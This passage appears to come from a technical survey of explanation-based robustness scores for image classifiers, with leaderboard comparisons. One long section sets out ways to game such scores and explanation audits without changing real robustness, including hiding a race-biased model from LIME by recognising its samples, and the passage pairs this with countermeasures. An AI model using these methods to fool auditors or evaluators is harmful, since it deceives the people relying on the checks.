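Subtract one model's score from the other's on each image, and let $s$ be the standard deviation of these differences. The average over 100 images has a standard error of $s/10$. By the usual 95% criterion, the gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors, so

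$$s < \frac{0.00002 \times 10}{1.96} \approx 0.0001.$$

That limit is about 0.014% of the score. If the difference between the two models varies more than this from image to image, their order could be noise. For the least and most robust of the three, which differ by 0.00005, the limit is about 0.00026. LIME also draws its partly blanked copies at random, which adds variation unless both models receive the same copies. Because the scores are rounded, a printed gap of 0.00002 could be anything from 0.00001 to 0.00003.

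The CIFAR-10 results are less fragile. With 3,000 images, the smallest gap, apart from the tie, is 0.0002, and $s$ can be as large as 0.0056, nearly 1% of the score.

The published brittle-score is 0.04% lower for the most robust ImageNet model than for the ordinary one, whereas loss-gradient norms on ImageNet typically differ by a factor of 50 or more between ordinary and robust models. Most of the score must therefore come from something the models share.

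The values also don't fit the formula if LIME is explaining probabilities. With $m$ superpixels and equally weighted copies, the squares of the coefficients add up to at most 1, apart from sampling error. The average absolute coefficient is then at most $1/\sqrt{m}$, or 0.13 for 60 superpixels, far below the published 0.6 to 0.74. Logits could produce larger coefficients, but the values would then probably differ much more between models, because their logits have different scales. Anyone repeating the experiment would first need to establish what these numbers represent.

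### Clean accuracy as a rival score

The good rank agreement might also arise simply because better networks tend to do better both on clean images and under attack. In order of increasing robust accuracy, the five robust CIFAR-10 models have clean accuracies of 84.36%, 87.03%, 85.36%, 86.68% and 92.23% on RobustBench, so clean accuracy alone ranks eight of the ten pairs correctly. For the four robust CIFAR-100 models, the clean accuracies are 53.83%, 56.87%, 60.86% and 69.15%, which rank all six pairs correctly.

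Clean accuracy therefore gets 14 of these 16 pairs right, while the brittle-score gets 15. This difference is too small to show that LIME weights provide any information about a robust model beyond its clean accuracy. The brittle-score does have the advantages of needing no labels and distinguishing the ordinary model from the robust ones. The ordinary CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard has a clean accuracy of 94.78%, higher than any of the robust models.

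Network size is another confounder, since the most robust network on each CIFAR dataset is also one of the largest. Only three pairs of robust models share an architecture. The brittle-score ranks two of these pairs correctly, both on CIFAR-100, and the third is the CIFAR-10 tie.

A more demanding test would compare models with similar clean accuracy. In one extreme case on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, a defended model has 91.23% clean accuracy and 62.54% robust accuracy, while another has 91.03% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy.

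### Loss-gradient norms on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the average L1 norm of the loss gradient on 10,000 ImageNet validation images for three architectures, each with ordinary and adversarial training. They also attacked the models with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Network | Training | Clean | AutoAttack | PGD, 10 steps | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
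| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 76.35 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 3013 |
| Swin-B | Ordinary | 84.84 | 0.00 | 2.77 | 3892 |
| Swin-L | Ordinary | 86.13 | 0.00 | 2.07 | 2408 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 63.99 | 34.96 | 39.98 | 56.82 |
| Swin-B | Adversarial | 76.86 | 56.16 | 59.25 | 37.42 |
| Swin-L | Adversarial | 78.53 | 59.56 | 61.33 | 33.73 |

The norm easily separates the robust models from the ordinary ones, since any cutoff between 57 and 2,408 works. It also orders the three robust models correctly, but so does clean accuracy, and a random score would do so one time in six. Over all six models, the norm and AutoAttack agree on 12 of the 15 pairs. The other three pairs, all between ordinary models, tie at 0% under AutoAttack, so tau is 0.80.

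The norms of the ordinary models differ by a factor of 1.6, but these models all have the same robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The norms of the robust models differ by a similar factor, 1.7, but their robust accuracies differ by almost 25 percentage points. Under the weaker PGD attack, the ordinary models no longer tie, but the norm ranks only one of their three pairs correctly.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also split the images by the outcome of the PGD attack. For the robust ResNet-50, the average norm was 11.78 where the attack failed and 86.82 where it succeeded. The second group must include images that the network misclassified before any attack, because otherwise the two averages would not combine to the overall 56.82. These images made up about three fifths of the group, and they tend to have large loss gradients because the network gives the correct class a low probability.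 The average norm therefore partly measures clean errors, which weakens the evidence that it identifies fragile images and may explain why it ranks the robust models in the same order as clean accuracy.

The ordinary ResNet-50 shows that an image with a small norm can still be vulnerable to attack. PGD failed on 0.25% of the images (about 25), where the norm averaged only 0.030, but AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to 0.00%. The network was probably so confident on these images that the loss gradient, which PGD relies on, had almost vanished.

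### CLEVER and the Noise Sensitivity Score

Several scores avoid a full attack without using an explanation map. CLEVER, which Weng and colleagues introduced in 2018, resembles linearized robustness, but it looks for the steepest gradient in a ball $B(x)$ around the image instead of using the gradient at the image. For an L2 budget it estimates

$$\min_{j\neq c}\;\frac{z_c(x)-z_j(x)}{\max_{x'\in B(x)}\|\nabla z_c(x')-\nabla z_j(x')\|_2}.$$

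If the margin is 2 and the gradient difference has length 1 at the image but 4 at the steepest nearby point, linearized robustness is 2, while dividing the margin by the maximum length gives 0.5. This second ratio is a lower bound on the robustness radius if the maximum is exact and the ratio does not exceed the radius of the ball over which the maximum is taken. CLEVER estimates the maximum from gradients at random points, using a statistical model of extreme values. It can miss steep places between those points, as it does on Goodfellow's network with rounded pixels. It also needs many gradients per image, so it is much slower than computing a plain gradient norm.

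Agarwal, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *An Explainable Adversarial Robustness Metric for Deep Learning Neural Networks*, proposed the Noise Sensitivity Score. It assumes that the attacker picks one direction and only increases the distance. Let $y_i$ be an error value for class $i$, lowest for the predicted class $t$, and let $s_i$ be the rate at which $y_i$ changes in the attack direction. The score is

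$$\min_{j:\,s_t>s_j}\;\frac{y_j-y_t}{s_t-s_j},$$

which is the time until the first rival class overtakes the predicted one if the rates stay constant. A gap of 2 that closes at a rate of 4 gives a score of 0.5. If no rival is gaining, the image gets a fixed maximum score. To compare networks, Agarwal and colleagues take all scores below 5 and compute their skewness, a statistic that is high when most values are low and a few are much higher. A high skewness should mean a fragile network.

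They tested three networks each on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and four on ImageNet, with two single-step attacks. Skewness at the smallest noise level ranks all 30 pairs in the same order as the error rate at the largest level. The error rate at the smallest level ranks only 26 of them in that order, so skewness predicted some results that a weak attack did not.

The test was easy, though, because it included no adversarially trained networks or multi-step attacks, and the largest noise level on colour images was 0.75/256, less than a tenth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Skewness also doesn't depend on the overall size of the scores. A network with scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 on three images has the same skewness as one with scores of 1, 1 and 4, even though an attacker would have to change each image ten times as much to fool the second network.

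### ROBY and RDI

ROBY and RDI measure how well a network separates the classes internally. Both use the feature vectors that a late layer produces for clean images, and group the images by predicted class, so they need neither labels nor gradients. Song, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *RDI*, define the Robustness Difference Index as

$$\mathrm{RDI} = \frac{B-W}{\max(B,W)},$$

where $W$ is the average distance from an image's features to the centre of its class, and $B$ is the average distance from the class centres to their common centre. If $B$ is 10 and $W$ is 6, RDI is 0.4. A higher value should mean a more robust model.

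Jin and colleagues proposed ROBY in 2022. For each pair of classes, it adds their spreads and subtracts the distance between their centres, then averages the results over all pairs. A lower value should mean a more robust model. Before combining the distances, ROBY rescales them within each model to run from 0 to 1. Song and colleagues object that this rescaling makes the results incomparable between models.

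Their results support the objection. They tested six networks on each of four image datasets and seven on Tiny ImageNet, and averaged each network's accuracy over four attacks. RDI correctly ranks all 81 pairs of networks tested on the same dataset, while ROBY correctly ranks only 50. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 together, ROBY gets 22 of 45 pairs right, which is no better than guessing.

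RDI's perfect result is less impressive because the attacks were weak. On CIFAR-10, PGD was allowed perturbations of up to 0.1, but it took ten steps of 0.0025, so it could move at most 0.025 from its starting point. The networks, which apparently had ordinary training, kept between 9% and 25% accuracy on average. AutoAttack reduces the ordinary CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench to 0.0% accuracy at 8/255, less than a third of PGD's 0.1 limit. A strong attack would probably have reduced every network's accuracy to about zero, leaving no differences to rank.

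On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, clean accuracy puts 35 of 36 pairs in the right order, almost as well as RDI does. It does poorly on the other three datasets, where RDI still agrees with the attack results, so RDI is not just a substitute for clean accuracy. Song and colleagues also report that adversarial training raised RDI in almost all cases, but they don't test whether RDI ranks adversarially trained models correctly.

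RDI measures distances between features, but an attacker changes pixels, so a network can keep its classes far apart in feature space and still change its prediction after a tiny change to the image. RobustBench lists two defences that trained networks to separate or cluster the features of each class, *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* and *ClusTR*, with robust accuracies of 0.28% and 0.00%. Nobody appears to have published RDI scores for these networks, but computing them would be an obvious test of RDI.

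### Cost in passes, labels and access

Computing time depends on hardware, so counting passes through the network gives a better comparison. The table counts each forward or backward run as one pass, as Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues do for training. These counts exclude other computation, such as fitting LIME's regression.

| Measure | Passes per image | Correct labels | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
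| RDI | 1 | No | Features |
| Loss-gradient norm | 2 | Yes | Weights |
| Alignment | 2 | No | Weights |
| Mean Observed Dissimilarity, one budget | About 6 | Usually | Weights |
| Linearized robustness, CIFAR-10 | 11 | No | Weights |
| PGD, 10 steps | 21 | Yes | Weights |
| Evenness of Integrated Gradients, 50 points | 100 | No | Weights |
| PGD, 100 steps | 201 | Yes | Weights |
| Linearized robustness, ImageNet | 1,001 | No | Weights |
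| Brittle-score | 1,000 | No | Outputs |
| AutoAttack, image that survives | About 8,800 | Yes | Weights |

The AutoAttack figure assumes the default settings. A fragile model takes far less computation to evaluate than a robust one, because the later attacks run only on images the model still classifies correctly, and few of those remain.

Song and colleagues report that RDI took 4.43 seconds on average and a PGD evaluation took 133.39 seconds, about 30 times as long. Their PGD attack ran for 10 or 40 steps, depending on the dataset, so most of the saving comes from skipping those steps. An explanation-based score as simple as the gradient norm also skips them and should take only a few times as long as RDI, so most of the saving is not specific to RDI.

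The brittle-score is slower to compute than a 100-step PGD attack, so any advantage must come from needing no labels or less access to the model. The first advantage is weak, because an attack can also run without labels by trying to change the model's own prediction. Combining its success rate with the clean accuracy gives a reasonable idea of robust accuracy, although measuring clean accuracy requires labels. When only the model's outputs are available, the natural comparison is Square Attack, which uses up to 5,000 queries per image at AutoAttack's default setting. LIME uses fewer queries (1,000), but Square Attack can produce actual adversarial examples.

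### Leaderboards and attacks in 2026

*VanillaBench* counts 186 robust models on four RobustBench leaderboards: 98 for CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget, 20 for CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget, 38 for CIFAR-100 and 30 for ImageNet. In April 2026, the best robust accuracy was 73.71% on the CIFAR-10 L-infinity leaderboard and about 42.7% on the CIFAR-100 leaderboard. The most robust CIFAR-10 model that Vora and Samala scored had fallen to eleventh place.

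Ordering robust models matters because many of them have similar robust accuracies. In the CIFAR-10 list, 60 of the 98 defended models fall between 50% and 65%. With 10,000 test images, a robust accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about half a percentage point, so reversing two models that are closer than that should count little against a score.

The leaderboards are somewhat out of date. The newest CIFAR-10 entries are from 2024, and some published records may be missing. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reported beating the previous ImageNet record for L-infinity by 11.4 percentage points with ViT-g, a very large vision transformer. But the ranking in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) puts a Swin-L first.

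AutoAttack remains the usual measure of robustness, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls it the standard tool. Researchers do not always run it in full. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* leaves out FAB, one of its four attacks, and reports robust accuracies about 0.5 percentage points above those on the leaderboard.

AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. MeanSparse, which modifies a trained network, reaches 75.28% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, which would put it first on RobustBench. An attack adapted to the modification lowers the figure to 73.10%, and RobustBench ranks it second. The correction is larger for another model, from 71.28% to 64.20%. A comparison should therefore use the lower figure wherever RobustBench gives one.

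No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested explanation-based scores on many leaderboard models. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) comes closest, screening ten robust CIFAR-10 models with a version of RDI and with the average L2 norm of the loss gradient. It reports a tau of 0.82 between RDI and AutoAttack, and 0.54 for the gradient norm alone, which is a size score.

Recomputing tau from the ten published values gives 0.87 for RDI and 0.78 for the gradient norm. Three of the ten model names don't match the robust accuracies beside them. For example, the model listed as a ResNest with 60.27% is a WideResNet on the leaderboard, where the ResNest has 62.79%. Talluri also gives the time for a full AutoAttack run as about 360 seconds in one place and between 1,080 and 5,420 seconds in another. He treats a large gradient norm as a sign of gradient masking, but the two models he flags for it are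 simply the two least robust of the ten. The results are compatible with the gradient norm ranking robust models fairly well, but they are too unreliable to establish that it does.

A proper test would take little compute. Computing one loss gradient for each of 1,000 images on all 98 defended CIFAR-10 models would take 196,000 passes, about as many as AutoAttack needs for 22 images on which all its attacks fail. The test should include the failed defences at the bottom of the list, which have robust accuracy close to zero but clean accuracy around 90%.

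## How a model can be altered to earn a better score

The developers of the models compared so far had no reason to influence an explanation-based score, but they would if buyers or regulators relied on it. A developer might then want a better score without the lower clean accuracy and longer training that usually come with real robustness. Some alterations improve the score without changing any of the model's decisions, so its true robust accuracy stays the same. Others change a few decisions, but not in a way that protects against attacks.

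### Adding one function to every logit

*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) shows that a model's logit gradients can be changed almost arbitrarily without changing its output probabilities. Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit adds $\nabla g$ to each logit gradient, but the probabilities and the loss gradient stay the same because $g(x)$ cancels in the softmax.

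The following example is not from their paper. Take the two-pixel image $x = (3,4)$ and a classifier with the logits

$$z_1 = 4x_1 - 3x_2 + 2, \qquad z_2 = x_1 + x_2 - 6.$$

At this image the logits are 2 and 1, so the model predicts the first class. The gradient of $z_1$ is $(4,-3)$, which is at right angles to the image, so the alignment is 0. The developer now adds $g(x) = \tfrac{c}{2}\|x\|_2^2$ to both logits. The gradient of $g$ is $cx$, so with $c = 10$ the gradient of the first logit becomes $(4,-3) + (30,40) = (34,37)$. The alignment is then

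$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|3\cdot 34 + 4\cdot 37|}{\sqrt{34^2+37^2}} = \frac{250}{50.25} \approx 4.98,$$

and the maximum for this image is 5. Both logits have risen by 125, and the probabilities are still 0.73 and 0.27.

Binarized alignment uses the difference between the two logit gradients. This difference is $(3,-4)$ before the change and $(34,37)-(31,41) = (3,-4)$ after it, so the score stays at 1.4. The loss gradient for the first class also stays the same, at 0.27 times $(-3,4)$.

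A developer can also choose the gradient exactly. If $g(x) = r(x) - \max_j z_j(x)$, the predicted class's logit equals $r(x)$ on every image, for any function $r$.

- If $r(x) = \tfrac12\|x\|_2^2$, the gradient is the image itself, and the alignment is always at its maximum.
- If $r$ is constant, the gradient is zero, the best possible value for a size score that uses this logit. Grad-CAM maps of the predicted class are blank, so the Mean Observed Dissimilarity (MOD) is 0 if it compares such maps.
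- If $r$ is the sum of all pixel values, the plain gradient is perfectly even and never changes under attack.

The addition has no effect on scores that use the loss, the probabilities or the differences between logits. These include loss-gradient norms, linearized robustness, and a brittle-score whose LIME weights explain probabilities. The addition also requires a model with at least two logits. The Android malware detectors compare a single score with a threshold, so adding $g$ to that score would change their classifications.

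The loss doesn't determine the logit gradients, so it is puzzling that they have recognizable structure in ordinary networks. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a logit also acts as the logarithm of an unnormalized density, so its gradient shows which changes would make the image more typical of its class. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 to fit such densities better or worse. The better fit made the gradients easier to recognize and the worse fit made them noisier, but the network with the noisier gradients was more accurate (74.87% versus 72.20%, compared with 78.01% for ordinary training). They did not test these networks against attacks, but they conjecture that fitting the densities has effects similar to adversarial training, so the network with the clearer gradients may have been more robust.

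### Multiplying the logits by a constant

A developer can rescale the last layer's weights and biases to multiply every logit, and so every logit gradient, by a positive constant without changing any decision. For example, dividing the logits by 1,000 also divides any score that measures the size of the logit gradients by 1,000.

The effect on the loss gradient depends on whether the model is right. In a two-class problem, let $m$ be the correct class's logit minus the other one. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-am})$ after the change, and the length of its gradient is

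$$\|\nabla L\|_2 = \frac{a\,\|\nabla m\|_2}{1+e^{am}}.$$

As $a$ grows, the gradient vanishes on correctly classified images, where $m$ is positive, and eventually grows in proportion to $a$ on misclassified images, where $m$ is negative. As $a$ approaches zero, the gradient vanishes on both.

For LIME weights fitted to probabilities, consider $K$ classes and a small $a$. To first order,

$$p_c \approx \frac1K\big(1 + a\,(z_c-\bar z)\big),$$

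where $\bar z$ is the average logit. LIME's coefficients depend linearly on the outputs that it explains. If the regression includes a constant term, which absorbs the $1/K$, all coefficients shrink in proportion to $a$. For a large $a$, the probability is close to 1 on every blanked copy that keeps the predicted class and close to 0 on the others, so the weights depend only on whether blanking a segment changes the decision. If LIME explains logits instead, its weights grow or shrink by exactly the factor $a$.

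The table gives the loss gradient as a multiple of $\|\nabla m\|_2$. The LIME columns assume a picture with a single segment, whose weight is the probability with the segment minus the probability without it. The margin is 2 with the segment and either 1 or −1 without it.

| Multiplier | Loss gradient, $m=2$ | Loss gradient, $m=-2$ | LIME weight, margin falls to 1 | LIME weight, margin falls to −1 |
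|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.055 | 0.025 | 0.075 |
| 1 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.150 | 0.612 |
| 10 | 0.00000002 | 10.0 | 0.00005 | 1.00 |

Multiplying the logits by 10 can therefore backfire. If 90% of the test images have a margin of 2 and the rest have a margin of −2, the average loss gradient rises from 0.195 to 1.0 because of the misclassified images. Dividing the logits by 10 lowers the average to 0.046. Vora and Samala do not specify whether they fitted LIME to probabilities or to logits, but the division lowers the brittle-score in both cases. However, anyone who looks at the probabilities may notice a large divisor, because a model with ten classes would give each class about 10%.

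Linearized robustness, alignment, binarized alignment and the evenness of a gradient map are immune to rescaling, because the constant cancels in each of them.

### Bending the margin and flattening the gradient

The immunity of linearized robustness ends when the multiplier varies from image to image. As long as it is positive, the decisions still stay the same. In a two-class problem, multiplying both logits by $|m|^{-2/3}$ replaces the margin with its cube root. Where $m$ is positive, the new ratio is

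$$\frac{m^{1/3}}{\tfrac13\,m^{-2/3}\,\|\nabla m\|_2} = 3\,\frac{m}{\|\nabla m\|_2}.$$

Linearized robustness triples on every image, and the true radius stays the same. A hundredth root would multiply the score by 100.

A developer can go further and make the gradient vanish. Goodfellow's network did this by rounding the pixel values, but a smooth function works too. Before the image enters the network, replace each pixel value $x_i$ with

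$$s(x_i) = x_i - \frac{\sin(2\pi\cdot 255\,x_i)}{2\pi\cdot 255}.$$

Digital images contain only the values $k/255$ for whole numbers $k$. At these values the sine is zero, so $s$ returns the pixel value unchanged, and its slope, $1-\cos(2\pi k)$, is also zero. The classifier's output is the same as before for every digital image, including adversarial ones, but all its input gradients are zero. Adding $s$ would do little to improve scores based on LIME or Integrated Gradients, because both methods evaluate the model away from the original image, and $s$ never changes a value by more than 0.0007.

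Srinivas and Fleuret describe the opposite effect, in which adding a small, high-frequency sine wave to the loss makes its gradient large. A wave of height $\epsilon$ and frequency $m$ changes the loss by at most $\epsilon$, but it can change the L1 norm of the loss gradient by up to $m\epsilon D$, where $D$ is the number of pixel values. For a CIFAR-10 image, a wave with a height of 0.001 and a frequency of 1,000 can change the norm by as much as 3,072. This would worsen a score based on the gradient's size, but a developer could use such a wave to turn the gradient in a chosen direction.

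The next table applies the alterations to the two-pixel example. The norms are L2 norms.

| Score | Original | $g$ added, $c=10$ | Logits divided by 10 | Cube root of margin | Gradient flattened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit-gradient norm | 5.00 | 50.25 | 0.50 | 2.33 | 0 |
| Loss-gradient norm | 1.34 | 1.34 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Alignment | 0 | 4.98 | 0 | 4.00 | Undefined |
| Binarized alignment | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 | Undefined |
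| Linearized robustness | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | Infinite |
| True L2 radius | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | About 0.20 |

### Fine-tuning a network for chosen maps

The alterations above may be visible in the model's code or its outputs. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, instead hid the change in the ordinary weights of three ImageNet networks. They continued training each network on the usual loss plus a penalty that is low when the explanation maps look the way the developer wants. They manipulated Grad-CAM maps and maps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a class score back through the network and divides it among the units of each layer. They tried four goals:

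- Location: mark the same area, such as the picture's frame, in every image.
- Top-k: lower the values of the pixels that were most important in the original map.
- Center-mass: move the map's centre of mass as far away as possible.
- Active: in pictures that contain an elephant and a fire truck, swap the maps for the two classes.

The table shows the results for Grad-CAM. Each cell gives the loss of clean accuracy in percentage points, then the share of images on which the manipulation passed a success threshold that Heo and colleagues chose. The active goal has one share for each of the two classes.

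| Goal | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 0.9; 89% | 1.9; 97% | 0.7; 82% |
| Top-k | 0.3; 96% | 1.4; 99.9% | 1.3; 98% |
| Center-mass | 1.8; 81% | 1.4; 67% | 2.0; 73% |
| Active | 1.2; 1% and 70% | 0.2; 76% and 88% | 2.7; 4% and 0% |

For LRP, accuracy fell by 0.6 to 3.1 points. This drop is small compared with that from adversarial training, which lowered a ResNet-50's clean accuracy by 12 points in measurements by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues.

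To test whether the fine-tuned networks had begun to rely on other parts of the image, Heo and colleagues removed pixels in order of importance and measured the effect on DenseNet121's output. With the order taken from the original map, the outputs of the original and fine-tuned networks fell almost identically. Removing pixels in the order given by the manipulated map reduced the output less than removing them at random. The fine-tuned network still relied on much the same pixels, so the manipulated map was wrong.

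They also applied the location goal to an adversarially trained ResNet50 while continuing its adversarial training. Its accuracy under PGD stayed about the same, although its Grad-CAM maps changed completely. They did not compute robustness scores, but the location penalty pulls the maps of all images towards one fixed array, which should lower the network's MOD. A developer would probably have to include attacked images in the fine-tuning to keep their maps fixed too.

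Manipulating one kind of map affected the others unevenly. When the location penalty used LRP on ResNet50, the Grad-CAM maps were also misleading on 42% of the images, but when it used Grad-CAM, the LRP maps were misleading on only 0.8%. SmoothGrad was harder to manipulate, and Heo and colleagues could get visibly wrong SmoothGrad maps from VGG19 only with a drop of about ten percentage points in top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the right class is among the model's five most likely.

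In *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) found input gradients easier to manipulate. They trained ResNet-18 networks to recognize digits on cluttered backgrounds, pneumonia in chest X-rays, and hair colour, with a penalty that pushed the input gradients towards a patch in the top left corner. The networks were as accurate as those trained normally. Their SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps also became uninterpretable, although the penalty did not target them. These tasks have few classes and are much easier than ImageNet, which may allow larger changes to the gradients without a loss of accuracy.

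Fine-tuning a network for a high alignment score might accidentally make it more robust. Ganz and colleagues trained networks to have image-like gradients, and robust accuracy rose. But they gave each class a different target, and adding the same function to every logit can't produce that. A developer who only wants a high score would align the gradient of the predicted class, and adding one function to all the logits is enough to do that.

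### Adding a second network

In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) manipulated the loss gradient of language models. Adding the same function to every logit does not change this gradient. They trained a small second network to give nearly equal outputs for all classes but steep gradients at chosen words, and added its outputs to those of the original model. One can conceal the addition by combining the weights of both networks layer by layer into a single larger network and shuffling their order.

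For a model that judges whether a film review is positive, accuracy was 92.7% before the change and 92.8% after. The target was the first word of each sentence, and the table shows how often that word received the highest importance.

| Explanation | Original model | Combined model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 8.3% | 99.5% |
| SmoothGrad | 7.9% | 98.3% |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.2% | 2.8% |

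Wang and colleagues attribute the resistance of Integrated Gradients to implementation invariance, which means that two models with equal outputs on all inputs get equal maps. Plain gradients have this property too, so it can't be the whole explanation. More likely, the second network's steep but tiny changes cancel when Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along its path. The method was less resistant when the researchers first trained the original model to have small gradients. In that case, it ranked the first word highest in 47.8% of the sentences.

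In an image classifier, such an addition would make the loss gradient larger and so worsen a score based on the gradient's size. A developer could use it to improve scores that ignore size, such as binarized alignment or the evenness of a gradient map. It could also hinder gradient-based attacks. In the language models, an attack that replaces the words with the largest gradients chose irrelevant words because of the addition.

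### Answering LIME's samples differently

LIME's explanations depend on the model's outputs for artificial inputs. A developer who can recognize these inputs can decide what LIME will report. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, did this for models that use tables of data about people:

1. Take real records and perturb them in the way LIME does.
2. Train a detector to distinguish the perturbed records from the real ones.
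3. Use the real model $f$ for inputs that look real, and a harmless model $\psi$ for all others.

The real model in their tests was deliberately biased. On COMPAS, a dataset about the risk that defendants will reoffend, it used only race, while the harmless model used a feature unrelated to race. LIME ranked the unrelated feature first for every record withheld from training, even though the combined model made the same predictions as the biased one. The method worked well once the detector's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that ranges from 0 to 1, exceeded about 0.8.

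The deception by Slack and colleagues would not necessarily have improved a brittle-score. In one of their published explanations, it changed the coefficient for race from −0.42 to 0 and the coefficient for the harmless feature from 0 to 0.42, so the sum of the absolute values stayed at 0.42. $\psi$ could lower the brittle-score by returning the same output for every artificial image. No segment would then seem to matter, and all coefficients would be close to zero.

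The detector should easily recognise the images LIME has altered, because LIME usually replaces about half the segments with patches of uniform colour. This is an inference from how LIME works, since Slack and colleagues used only tabular data, and nobody appears to have tested the deception on the brittle-score. *Model-Manipulation Attacks Against Black-Box Explanations* (Hegde, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024) provides code for manipulating models to mislead such explanations, which could be a starting point for a test.

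The deception can't change a gradient score on real images, because the real model still processes them. It also leaves robust accuracy unchanged, unless the detector misclassifies attacked images as LIME's samples.

### Countermeasures and their gaps

The simplest countermeasure is to use the gradient of the difference between two logits, as Etmann and colleagues do in binarized alignment. A function $g$ added to every logit then cancels and can't improve the score. However, the length of this gradient still depends on the scale of the logits, and binarized alignment still depends on the zero point of the pixel values.

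Dividing the margin by the gradient's length, as linearized robustness does, also removes the effect of scale. A model can still earn a better score by bending the margin or flattening the gradient. An auditor can check the score by moving the image along the gradient by the predicted distance and seeing whether the class changes there. With the cube root in the two-pixel example, the class changes after only a third of that distance. A flattened gradient gives no direction to follow, which is itself a warning sign. In a real network, the prediction may also fail because the logits curve, so a mismatch doesn't prove manipulation.

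*Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling* (2020) counters the deception of LIME by drawing its samples differently, because the deception works only if the samples are easy to distinguish from real data. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2023) examines the samples to detect models that hide the features they use, and reveals those features. Making the brittle-score's samples harder to distinguish from real data would require realistic replacements for missing image segments, probably from an image generator. The new scores would not be comparable with the published ones.

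Comparing several explanation methods makes manipulation harder. The models that Slack and colleagues built to deceive LIME did not deceive SHAP, a related method that derives its weights from game theory. However, a developer who knows which methods an auditor uses can alter the model to defeat all of them, and Bhalla and colleagues spoiled three kinds of map with a penalty on only one of them. The methods also disagree about models nobody has manipulated, because they measure different things. An auditor would need to know how much disagreement is normal, and none of these studies provides a threshold.

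In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) mention another defence, which is to project the explanation onto the data manifold. A manipulated model can give the same outputs as the original on all realistic images and still have arbitrary gradients perpendicular to the manifold. The projection removes this perpendicular component. This helps explain why the model classified a natural photograph as it did, but it is unsuitable for a robustness score because it discards sensitivity off the manifold, which is a large part of what makes ordinary networks easy to attack.

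The most reliable check is to attack the model on a small random sample of images. Adding a function to the logits, rescaling them or bending the margin doesn't change the model's decisions, so none of these can protect an image that has an adversarial perturbation within the budget. They can still cause a gradient-based attack to fail. The check should therefore include a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits and an attack that uses no gradients, as AutoAttack does.

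Even 20 images can expose a large deception. If the developer claims a robust accuracy of 50%, the model should classify about ten of them correctly under attack. If the true figure is 5%, the chance that it classifies five or more correctly is about 0.3%. AutoAttack needs at most about 176,000 passes for this sample, and far fewer if the model is fragile. The auditor should have the model's weights, because a developer who provides only an online interface could recognize the auditor's queries and answer them with a different model.

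A small audit can't reliably rank models with similar robustness. Distinguishing a robust accuracy of 55% from one of 60% takes hundreds of images, so a developer could still use an altered score to rank above a slightly more robust competitor.

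## When the scores rank models wrongly without manipulation

A model can also get the wrong rank when nobody has tried to influence the score. One reason is that a gradient describes the model at a single point, while an attacker can choose any point within the budget.

### Flat at the image, steep nearby

In this example, an image is moved a distance $t$ in one direction, and no other direction matters. Two models start with the same margin of 2, but their margins fall differently as $t$ increases.

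| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Margin at distance $t$ | $2-4t$ | $2-0.1t-200t^2$ |
| Gradient norm at the image | 4 | 0.1 |
| Linearized robustness | 0.5 | 20 |
| True distance to the boundary | 0.5 | 0.10 |

Gradient size and linearized robustness both rank model B ahead of model A by a factor of 40, yet an attacker can fool B with a fifth of the perturbation needed to fool A. At a distance of 0.05, the slope of B's margin is already 20.1, five times that of A.

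A developer can mask a model's gradients by accident. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) cites earlier work on one example, adversarial training with single-step attacks. These attacks take one step along the gradient at the image. Training can therefore lower the loss by changing the shape of the loss surface so that this step produces a weak attack, without making the network robust to attacks with more steps.

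A score can allow for curvature if it includes the second derivative. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, derived a lower bound on the robustness radius for smooth networks. Let $\gamma$ be the margin over a rival class, $b$ the norm of the margin's gradient at the image, and $a$ the largest curvature in a ball around it. A perturbation of length $r$ can lower the margin by at most $br+\tfrac12ar^2$. Setting this equal to $\gamma$ and solving for $r$ gives

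$$r = \frac{-b+\sqrt{b^2+2a\gamma}}{a},$$

which holds as long as $r$ does not exceed the radius of the ball. For model B, with $a=400$, $b=0.1$ and $\gamma=2$, the bound is 0.10, the true distance.

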